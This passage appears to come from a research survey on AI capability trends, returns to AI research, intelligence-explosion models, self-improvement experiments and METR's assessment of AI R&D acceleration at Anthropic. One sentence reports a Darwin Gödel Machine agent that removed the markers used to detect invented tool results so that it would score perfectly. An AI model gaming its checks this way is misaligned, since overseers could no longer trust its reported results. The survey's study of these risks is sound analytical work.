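| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The intervals are calculated as if the shape of the curve were known, so they leave out most of the uncertainty. The average dates for reaching a 125-year horizon are two and a half years apart under the linear and quadratic curves, and the saturating curve rarely reaches that horizon at all. The analysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a specific date, but the data did not constrain that date, so the estimate stayed where the analyst's initial assumptions had put it.

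A commenter from METR objected that the analysis used only recent models, and guessed that including earlier ones would favour exponential or slightly faster growth. In a second run with all the models, still no curve clearly fitted best. The older models did add a visible kink, where growth sped up, that none of the smooth curves could match.

The time-horizon data available in early 2026 did not support a confident forecast of either a plateau or endless exponential growth. They did rule out ceilings below the time horizons AI had already reached, and each new record raises the lowest ceiling that remains possible.

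### The trend up to November 2026

Time horizons have grown faster since METR's first estimate. The Bayesian analysis found a doubling every 4.3 months when it fitted an exponential curve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of 20 November, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed those tasks because its older set had become too easy, and it had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

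The pace of doubling is much more certain than the length of any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. One untested possibility is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which would make long tasks appear shorter than they are and could also make the doubling time wrong.

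A consistent error of this kind would not change the doubling time, because it multiplies every time horizon by the same number. Even if all the horizons were ten times too long, at the current pace AI would reach any given length only about a year later than projected.

METR has also published cautions about time horizons from one of the main researchers behind the original paper. Time horizons are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. A 50% chance of success is also too low for work where mistakes are serious or hard to spot, so a company can't delegate every task shorter than the time horizon to AI. Very long horizons are hard to define because METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require them to work with others.

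The same researcher sees a good argument that the time horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. An AI that could do everything people can do, at any length, would have an infinite time horizon. METR's chart would therefore rise to infinity even if AI levelled off exactly at human ability, with the same capacity to persist and recover from mistakes. The time horizon measures how far AI is from matching people on long tasks, so it can't measure any progress after AI has matched them.

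The speed-up may also cover fewer kinds of task than METR's chart implies. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that tasks with hard-to-check answers may not have sped up as much. METR's November report included some such tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results are evidence that models are currently weaker at such tasks, but METR will have to give the same tests to several generations of models to find out whether progress is flattening.

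Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, claims that growth is slower outside METR's tests. OpenAI and Google have published data on how AI performs on real work inside their companies. Naam compares these data with time horizons estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

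A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real work followed METR's trend at the same pace, it would be about eighteen months behind. Naam's finding on growth matters more. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal time horizon rose much more slowly than the estimates did, which would widen the gap rather than keep real work a fixed time behind. But this record covers only four months at one company, and employees may give better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. If the gap keeps widening for another year, it will be a serious reason to doubt that METR's curve describes AI's usefulness in research.

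### Does an unexplained trend last as long again?

In his essay, Alexander accepts that every exponential trend ends but objects to the assumption that it will end soon. He argues that the best way to predict the end is to understand the process, as epidemiologists can when they know how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it. For trends that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that something will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

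The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the trend's lifetime. The trend then has an even chance of being in the first half of its lifetime, and so of lasting at least as long again. Alexander dates the trend in AI from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. It would end within two years only if more than seven-ninths of its lifetime had already passed, which has a two-ninths chance, or 22%. Seven more years is the median forecast, not the average, which is infinite because the rule leaves a small chance that the trend will last extremely long.

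The result depends heavily on when the trend began. The faster growth that started with reasoning models in 2024 was only two years old, so the rule gives it a 50% chance of ending within two more years. For the whole rise of deep learning since about 2012, that chance is 12.5%. The rule doesn't determine which trend to use, so someone who expects a plateau can choose the youngest.

The estimate also depends on whether we count years or doublings. GPT-2's time horizon in 2019 was perhaps two seconds, so reaching 27 hours took between fifteen and sixteen doublings. If the trend has as many doublings left as it has had so far, it will end in less than five years at the current pace, rather than the seven we get by counting years. Both are reasonable ways to apply the rule, and without knowing more, we have no reason to prefer one.

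The rule's forecast of how far AI will advance is even less certain than its forecast of how long growth will last. Seven more years of growth would multiply the time horizon about 4,000-fold if it doubled every seven months, and about ten-million-fold if it doubled every 3.6 months. The rule also gives an even chance that growth stops before the seven years are up. It is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure that the curve is about to bend, but it can't show that AI will reach any particular level, including superintelligence.

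The present may also not be a random moment in a trend's life. People start arguing about a trend once it has become impressive, which may be later than average. In 1976 the airspeed record had been rising for seventy years, so the rule would have given it an even chance of rising for seventy more. It has not risen since. One failure doesn't refute a rule about probabilities, but the record stopped rising for reasons that an engineer or economist could have examined at the time.

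We also know something about what drives AI's growth, so we can predict some limits without Lindy's law. For example, leading companies can't keep increasing their computing power faster than the world's supply for much longer. Alexander asks anyone who predicts a plateau to say which input will run short and to account for data centres and better algorithms.

*METR Time Horizons*, written when the doubling time was about three and a half months, attributed the fast growth to the cheap early stages of reinforcement learning. It forecast that once those stages were over, in 2026 or 2027, growth would return to one doubling every seven months. Growth would then be slower but still exponential, with no predicted ceiling. METR's November 2026 figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months, does not show this slowdown yet, but the forecast covers another year.

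## Estimates of how fast AI research gets harder

METR's time horizons grew while AI companies were hiring quickly and buying many more chips, so that growth doesn't show whether AI could keep up the same progress on its own. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much progress a given amount of research produces. They usually report the returns to research, r, which is the ratio of λ (the gain from adding researchers) to β (the rate at which easy ideas run out). In practice, r is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

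Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and λ is 1, so that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is about 11% less time at r = 1.2 and about 35% more at r = 0.7. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 6.3 years at r = 1.2, ten years at r = 1 and 53 years at r = 0.7. A smaller λ brings these figures closer together, but progress still speeds up only if r is above 1.

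Measuring λ and β separately is very hard. Their ratio, r, is easier to measure, because if effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if a field's research effort doubles three times while its software efficiency doubles four times, r is 4/3. Most published estimates are ratios of this kind, and people can dispute both growth rates.

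### Research productivity in other industries

The best-known evidence comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results in computer chips, farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole. Research productivity was falling in almost every case. For the whole economy it halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate. Smith recalls in *A golden age of science is coming* (2026) that such findings had persuaded many clever people that science was in terminal decline.

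Falling research productivity is compatible with very different values of r. The 18-fold rise in the effort behind each doubling of chip density is a little over four doublings of effort. Density doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, which gives chips an r of about 5. For the American economy, r was only about 0.3, because it took roughly three doublings of research to double productivity once. Self-improvement would accelerate dramatically if AI software resembled chips, but would soon become very slow if it resembled the whole economy.

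The economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu attribute much of the measured decline in American research productivity to changes in who becomes a researcher. When a profession expands, it may have to recruit less suited people, which lowers output per person even if good ideas are as easy to find as ever. Copies of an AI researcher would all be equally able, so to the extent that Ekerdt and Wu are right, human data understate the returns from adding AI researchers.

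### The first estimates for AI software

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, applied the same approach to software and estimated an r of 0.83 for computer chess. The standard error of 0.15 implies a 95% interval from 0.53 to 1.12. Each doubling would take 85% longer than the last at the bottom of that interval, and 7% less time at the top. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this the most detailed study of the question so far, and concludes that returns to software research may be high enough for faster-than-exponential growth, but that the evidence is not conclusive. Chess is also a narrow field, and improving a chess program may not get harder at the same rate as improving a language model.

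In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared rates of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers in each field. Software had probably improved faster than the research workforce had grown, which puts r above 1. Their estimates run from 1 to 4. The weakness of this method is that it measures research effort by headcount alone. Researchers also had more computing power for experiments every year, so the estimates attribute to the researchers any progress that came from the added computing power.

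Two later studies repeated the exercise. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Thomas Houlden, 2025) used computer vision, while *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) looked at both vision and language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published figures. The table's last column converts each central estimate into doubling times, again with λ set to 1.

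| Study | Evidence | Central r | Range | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer than the last |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1–4 | between the same and 41% shorter |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 11% shorter |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% shorter |
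| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% shorter |

Most central estimates are above 1, but two of them come from the same field, so they are not fully independent. The language-model estimate is the highest and the most relevant to current AI. Three of the five ranges span the threshold, so those studies are consistent with either an explosion or a slowdown.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

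Tadepalli, who works at the research institute GovAI, objects to an assumption behind all of these figures. The standard equation simply adds up research labour, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and that some number of copies of a mediocre AI would do better than an excellent one.

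Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many interdependent tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do some. The numbers of people and chips are fixed, but AI can improve in two ways: capability, which is the share of tasks it can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work it gets out of each chip on those tasks. Efficiency includes doing the tasks better as well as doing them with less computing power.

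If AI becomes more efficient but doesn't learn to do new tasks, the tasks that still need people eventually limit research. Suppose AI can do half the tasks in unlimited quantity, and human researchers concentrate on the other half. With Tadepalli's preferred value for how easily one task can make up for another, research output can rise at most about sixfold. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. These limits are high but fixed, so progress eventually slows unless AI keeps learning to do more of the remaining tasks.

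If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the same chips must be spread across more tasks. If AI supplies as much total labour as the human staff, research output can be at most double what the people could produce alone, even if AI can do nearly every task. Efficiency gains enlarge the AI workforce, much as population growth enlarges a human one. Without them, progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

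An explosion therefore requires two kinds of returns to both be above 1, so the lower one determines the outcome. Efficiency returns are r, applied to the cost of running AI instead of training it. Capability returns are the number of times the limit imposed by human-only tasks doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

Tadepalli estimates that the computing power needed for a given piece of work falls about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading AI companies grow about 2.4-fold a year. Those rates give efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to keep the loop going.

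Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli infers the share AI can do from METR's time horizons. If AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, the share of working hours it could take over depends on how those hours are divided among short and long tasks. In METR's test suite, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the hours still left to people. If people were still needed for half the work, one doubling would leave them with 20% and another with 8%. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and excludes the rest, which came from larger training runs, because a company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep making its training runs larger.

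The estimated capability returns are 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate assumes that each doubling of the time horizon covers 60% of the remaining work, a figure based on only 15 tasks, which took people between 4 and 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli includes tasks of one to four hours, the figure falls to about 30%, which by itself would cut the capability returns to about 1.4. METR also chose its tasks because a program could score them, so they may not represent a researcher's working year well. Time horizons have grown faster since Tadepalli's data ended, but this barely changes the result because efficiency is usually the tighter limit.

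To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible range of each input:

- Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, which produced an explosion.
- Capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not in 37%.
- Efficiency improved fast enough but capability did not in 7%.
- Neither did in the remaining 7%.

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, because returns to efficiency were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. A government that wanted to prevent an explosion could therefore try to lower the returns to efficiency, and at the central estimate a reduction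 of only about 6% would be enough.

The model has three large omissions. It uses chips only to run AI researchers, not for training runs or experiments, and a shortage of either could stop an explosion that the model predicts. It also assumes that people always do some share of the work, which rules out the full automation that Eth and Davidson studied. Finally, it treats an AI with better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue as only a more efficient worker. The last two omissions could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

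### Can more researchers replace more experiments?

Automated AI researchers need chips both to think of ideas and to test them. If every idea requires a large training run, a million of these researchers with a fixed stock of chips will spend most of their time waiting to run tests. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) looked for this effect in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

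Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. Above 1, enough of either can make up for a shortage of the other. When they counted all the computing power that a company used for research, the estimate was 2.58. When they counted only how many experiments the company could run at the scale of the leading models, it was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

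These results lead to very different predictions for a company that gets a hundred times as many researchers with no extra chips. If people and chips start out equally important, research output rises about 35-fold with an elasticity of 2.58 and doesn't rise at all with an elasticity of zero.

The two measures diverge because leading models have grown along with the supply of chips. A company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments of a given size, but if its largest model has also grown tenfold, it can run no more experiments at full scale than before. So the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

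Some evidence suggests that small experiments often can't show how much a change will help at larger scale. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose value depends on scale. Someone who tested one of these changes only on a small model might have concluded that it barely helped.

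The bottleneck objection has good replies, though none removes it. Better training methods reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can test more ideas each year, provided the tests don't require the largest possible run. Better researchers can also waste fewer experiments. And researchers can sometimes predict the results of large runs from small ones, as Khatri and colleagues did when they forecast the outcome of a long reinforcement learning run from its early stages. All of these depend more on the researchers' skill than on their number, so the bottleneck is a stronger argument against an intelligence explosion driven by millions of average researchers than against one driven by a few thousand brilliant ones.

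Past data are unlikely to settle the matter, because companies have nearly always added people and chips together. Ho and Whitfill call for experiments instead. For example, a company could give equal-sized teams of AI agents the same research problem but very different amounts of computing power, then check whether the discoveries made by the teams with less still worked in a full-sized model.

### The sceptical estimates of autumn 2026

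Ramez Naam estimated in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which is much more pessimistic than any of the central figures above. Naam measures the loop with a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. Tadepalli says this model relies on direct measurements of how strongly one quantity responds to another, while his own derives those responses from assumptions about tasks.

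On the simplest reading, Naam's figure means that each gain in AI currently causes a further gain only a tenth to a fifth as large. A 10% improvement from outside the loop would then lead to another 1 to 2%, and so on, until the total levelled off at about 11 to 12.5%. Chalmers described the same kind of series, but with gains that shrink more slowly.

According to Smith's summary, Naam supports the calculation by noting that OpenAI's data show AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. He adds that each increase in AI capability should speed up research by less than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. He also suggests that companies may need better AI just to maintain their present speed, in which case automation would offset the growing difficulty of research without making progress any faster. In a follow-up post, Naam argues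 that swarms of AI agents achieve less than many people believe, which would mean a low λ.

The main problem with Naam's figure is that it describes the present loop. While people still do part of the research, they slow the whole process, so we should expect a weak loop even if r is well above 1. In Tadepalli's model, the loop can strengthen as AI takes over the remaining tasks. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models lack basic abilities to learn and that this limits their productivity. If that is what makes the loop weak, it could strengthen abruptly once someone fixes the problem, and until then Naam's low figure may be accurate.

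Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data are needed. Smith, who published the essay, is agnostic about its conclusion and thinks the argument rests on a lot of assumptions.

In November the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas published another sceptical analysis, *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* Unlike Naam, who saw no sign of acceleration, they accept that AI progress has sped up. But research spending has also risen, and Smith reports that they found each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimate an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

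One of Thorstad's critics pointed out that rising difficulty alone doesn't rule out an explosion. It also matters how steeply the difficulty rises. With λ at 1, an r of 1.2 means that each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.8 times as much research as the one before, and an r of 0.7 means about 2.7 times as much. The dividing line for an explosion is 2 times as much. Spending figures are a rough guide to where AI stands, since they combine the amount of research with researchers' salaries and chip prices. An AI that became cheaper to run would also make research cheaper, which has not happened with human researchers.

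Patel disputes that the easy ideas are running out. In the essay that Smith quotes, he compares AI research to mathematics, where current models excel. Those models found easy results that people had overlooked, by being extremely persistent and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. An idea that is hard for people to find may be easy for an AI, so a β estimated from human research could be too pessimistic. However, a backlog of overlooked ideas would eventually be used up, and checking a proof takes far fewer resources than training a model to test an idea.

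GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* is more confident than the paper by GovAI's own researcher. It argues from preliminary evidence that the loop could overcome both diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate. Part of its argument is that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

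Such a jump could bring a period of very rapid progress even if the sceptics are right that r is below 1. Suppose automation multiplies the research workforce by a thousand and r is 0.7. Progress starts to slow down immediately, but from a much higher speed. In the standard equation, efficiency has to double about 23 times before progress falls back to its pace before the jump, whatever the value of λ. There may not be room for that much improvement, and a shortage of chips for experiments could shrink the initial jump to almost nothing.

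### Why the estimates disagree

The largest disagreement is over how fast algorithms improve. Tadepalli combines four measurements, and the table shows the value of r that each would give alone, assuming the same staff growth.

| What researchers measured | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score in science, after removing hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
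| Computing power to train language models to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing power to classify images at a fixed accuracy | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model innovations that help equally at every scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The lowest figure comes from the study by Gundlach's team, and it is so low because it excludes innovations that help larger models more. Excluding them makes sense for estimating what better algorithms would achieve if models stopped growing. But a company that already does enormous training runs could still discover innovations that work only at that scale, and the figure doesn't count those.

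The highest figure is the closest to the quantity Tadepalli's model uses, since it concerns the cost of running AI. He gives it half the weight in his average, but it comes from a small number of open models over about a year and a half. Its 90% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.75-fold a year, which would put r anywhere between 0.5 and 2.2. Averaging only the other three figures would give an r of 0.78, so the choice of weights can move the central estimate across the threshold.

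Progress could look far faster when measured by prices. The raw price of a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Much of that fall came from better chips, changes in what companies charge, and extra spending on training to produce models that are cheap to run. Researchers have to remove these effects to isolate the contribution of better algorithms, and the results depend on the method they use.

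The growth of research effort is uncertain too. Tadepalli's central estimate of r, 1.07, measures effort by staff at the leading companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. If experiments count as a research input alongside people, effort has grown about 3.2-fold a year and r falls to 0.80. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector have grown by only about 23% a year, and using that rate would raise r to about 4.4, but the sector includes many people who have little to do with the most advanced models. The company figure may overstate the growth in effort, because some of the people the leading companies hired were already doing AI research elsewhere.

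The two halves of the fraction also often come from different years. Tadepalli measures hiring mostly since late 2022, but two of the four efficiency figures cover 2012 to 2023. If the research workforce grew more slowly in that earlier period, dividing the progress from those years by the recent hiring rate makes the returns look too low. Tadepalli also assumes that people did nearly all of the research in the data. As AI does more of the work, a company's headcount reflects less of its total research effort, and estimates based on headcount will make the returns look too high.

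## AI systems observed improving AI

Estimates based on past data mostly reflect how productive human researchers have been. A more direct test is to let AI systems work on AI and record whether each improvement helps produce the next.

### Loops that run without people

In many experiments, an AI system revises its own answers, training data or code for several rounds. The results have been more varied than *Humanity in the Age of AI* suggests. It says that all of these experiments produced modest gains for one or two rounds and then levelled off.

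Self-Refine, a method that Aman Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, comes closest to that description. A language model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, with no further training. When the task was to write text that included a long list of words, the average score rose from 29.0 for first drafts to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 after one, two and three rounds of revision. The gains of 11.3, 6.4 and 3.0 points roughly halved each time, as in Walsh's series. If they kept halving, the score would never pass 53.

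In 2024 Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta had a model write several answers to each request and grade them, then trained it to write answers more like the ones it preferred. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round of training and 20.4% after two. The second gain was almost as large as the first, but two rounds are too few to establish a trend. The answers also more than doubled in length, and the AI judge that compared them tended to favour long answers.

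The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, ran for much longer. It rewrites its own scaffolding, the code that gives a language model its tools and instructions. In each round, it picks coding agents from an archive, has them study their failures on a programming test and change their own code, and adds the working versions to the archive. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20%. The average gain was less than half a percentage point per round, but progress continued far beyond the second round. Earlier improvements also helped produce later ones. When the original agent had to make all the changes, progress tapered off sooner.

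The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released Autoresearch in March 2026. An AI agent edits the program that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes, and keeps the change if the new model predicts text better. In about two days it tried some 700 changes and kept about 20. Combined, the changes it kept cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is automated research but not recursive self-improvement, because the small model never replaced the agent.

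### Why closed loops stall

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) review many such systems in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* and conclude that most level off quickly. One cause is that the underlying model usually stays the same, so each round leaves less untapped ability for the next. Claude Sonnet 4, released in the same month as the Darwin Gödel Machine, solved over 70% of tasks on the full version of that system's programming test with only simple tools. The newer model therefore outperformed an older one whose surrounding code had been rewritten over 80 rounds.

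A loop also stalls when the judge is no better than the system it judges. Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to school mathematics problems, without telling it which were wrong. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right. A review that corrects 40% of the mistakes gains 20 answers, but if it also spoils 5% of the correct answers, it loses about 48. As the system improves, there are more correct answers that a review could spoil, so the judge has to keep improving too.

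Outside tests avoid this problem, but a system can learn to pass the test without doing the task. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes an agent that was asked to stop inventing the results of tools it hadn't used. The agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect invented results.

Finally, models that learn from their own output can lose diversity, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose one document in 1,000 covers an unusual subject, and a model writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them covers the subject, in which case every later generation of models loses it. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that even a small share of AI-written text can cause model collapse. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that the damage stays limited if each generation also trains on the original human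 data.

All of these causes come from how the experimenters set up the loop. A company that runs into one of them can train a new model, collect new data or write a harder test. Even a closed loop can improve a great deal if its results are scored perfectly, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing only against itself. So a plateau in a loop with a fixed model and test is weak evidence that AI research as a whole would level off. It is better evidence about what people still contribute. As *Humanity in the Age of AI* points out, people decide what these systems may change and how to score the results, and a research process that ran without people would need AI to make those decisions well.

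Zhang and colleagues suspect a deeper limit. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in the 1940s that machines below some minimum complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for AI, which a system would cross once it could obtain and use a sufficiently complete description of its own workings. They judge that current models are below it. The threshold might matter for a system that rewrites itself without outside help. It matters less for AI research in general, since people built today's models without a complete description of their own brains, and an AI can study its successor's code and test results from the outside.

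### Can AI choose good experiments?

AI research also requires skill in deciding what to test and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures part of this skill. An AI receives a research problem and designs experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the AI uses the results to design the next ones. Every model works with the same coding agent, so a model can't score well just by being a better programmer. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of real time.

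The main score is efficiency, so a model that matches the best human result with half the computing power counts as twice as good. Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and compared models with the best human attempt at each. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

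Such efficiency would ease a shortage of chips for experiments. However, when the same tests are measured by the score at the end of an attempt, progress has not accelerated, and performance has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Perhaps scores on these tasks level off well before the computing budget runs out, so a more efficient model reaches the plateau sooner but finishes little higher. If so, better experimental judgement is saving time and chips but not yet producing discoveries that a slower researcher would have missed.

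Models also do worse on less tidy work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of its employees. Choosing between research ideas seems to be a particular weakness. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. They estimate that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so the model's margin over chance was a little over a third of the human researchers' margin.

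In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched researchers on the broad direction of a field but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This method penalises originality, since a good idea that no researcher published that year would count as a miss.

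These results are consistent with each other if AI is strong where an experiment returns a score and weaker where someone has to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing. That weakness could limit automated research, just as a poor judge limits a closed loop. But it could shrink quickly, since experimental judgement was improving slowly only until late 2025.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The closest look at AI self-improvement inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had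 between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this last estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

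The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. METR thinks other factors contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

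Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips deserve part of the credit. Tadepalli uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour and C is the computing power available for research. Doubling both makes progress twice as fast, but doubling labour alone makes it only 1.46 times as fast. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can increase the chips it uses for experiments without making its largest training runs grow faster.

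*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI must be helping each researcher if it has doubled the pace of progress. Part of that progress comes from larger training runs, whose growth has not sped up, so software must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour has increased, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so AI must be multiplying labour by four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. If Tadepalli is right that chips for experiments increased too, a smaller multiple would be enough.

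Workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up are unreliable. Anthropic's employees informally report that AI multiplies their work about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure. But METR (2026), reviewing an earlier risk report from Anthropic, found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. Measures of output can also mislead. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

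Outsiders can't check METR's main conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers. The company's public account had also been more reassuring than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", but in the private version of the same report called an overall figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning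 threshold.

There are reasons to take the assessment seriously despite the missing evidence. METR accepted no payment, and according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected to find much acceleration. But most of the public evidence is test scores, which may exaggerate or understate progress on harder work. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

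### More agents, few more experiments

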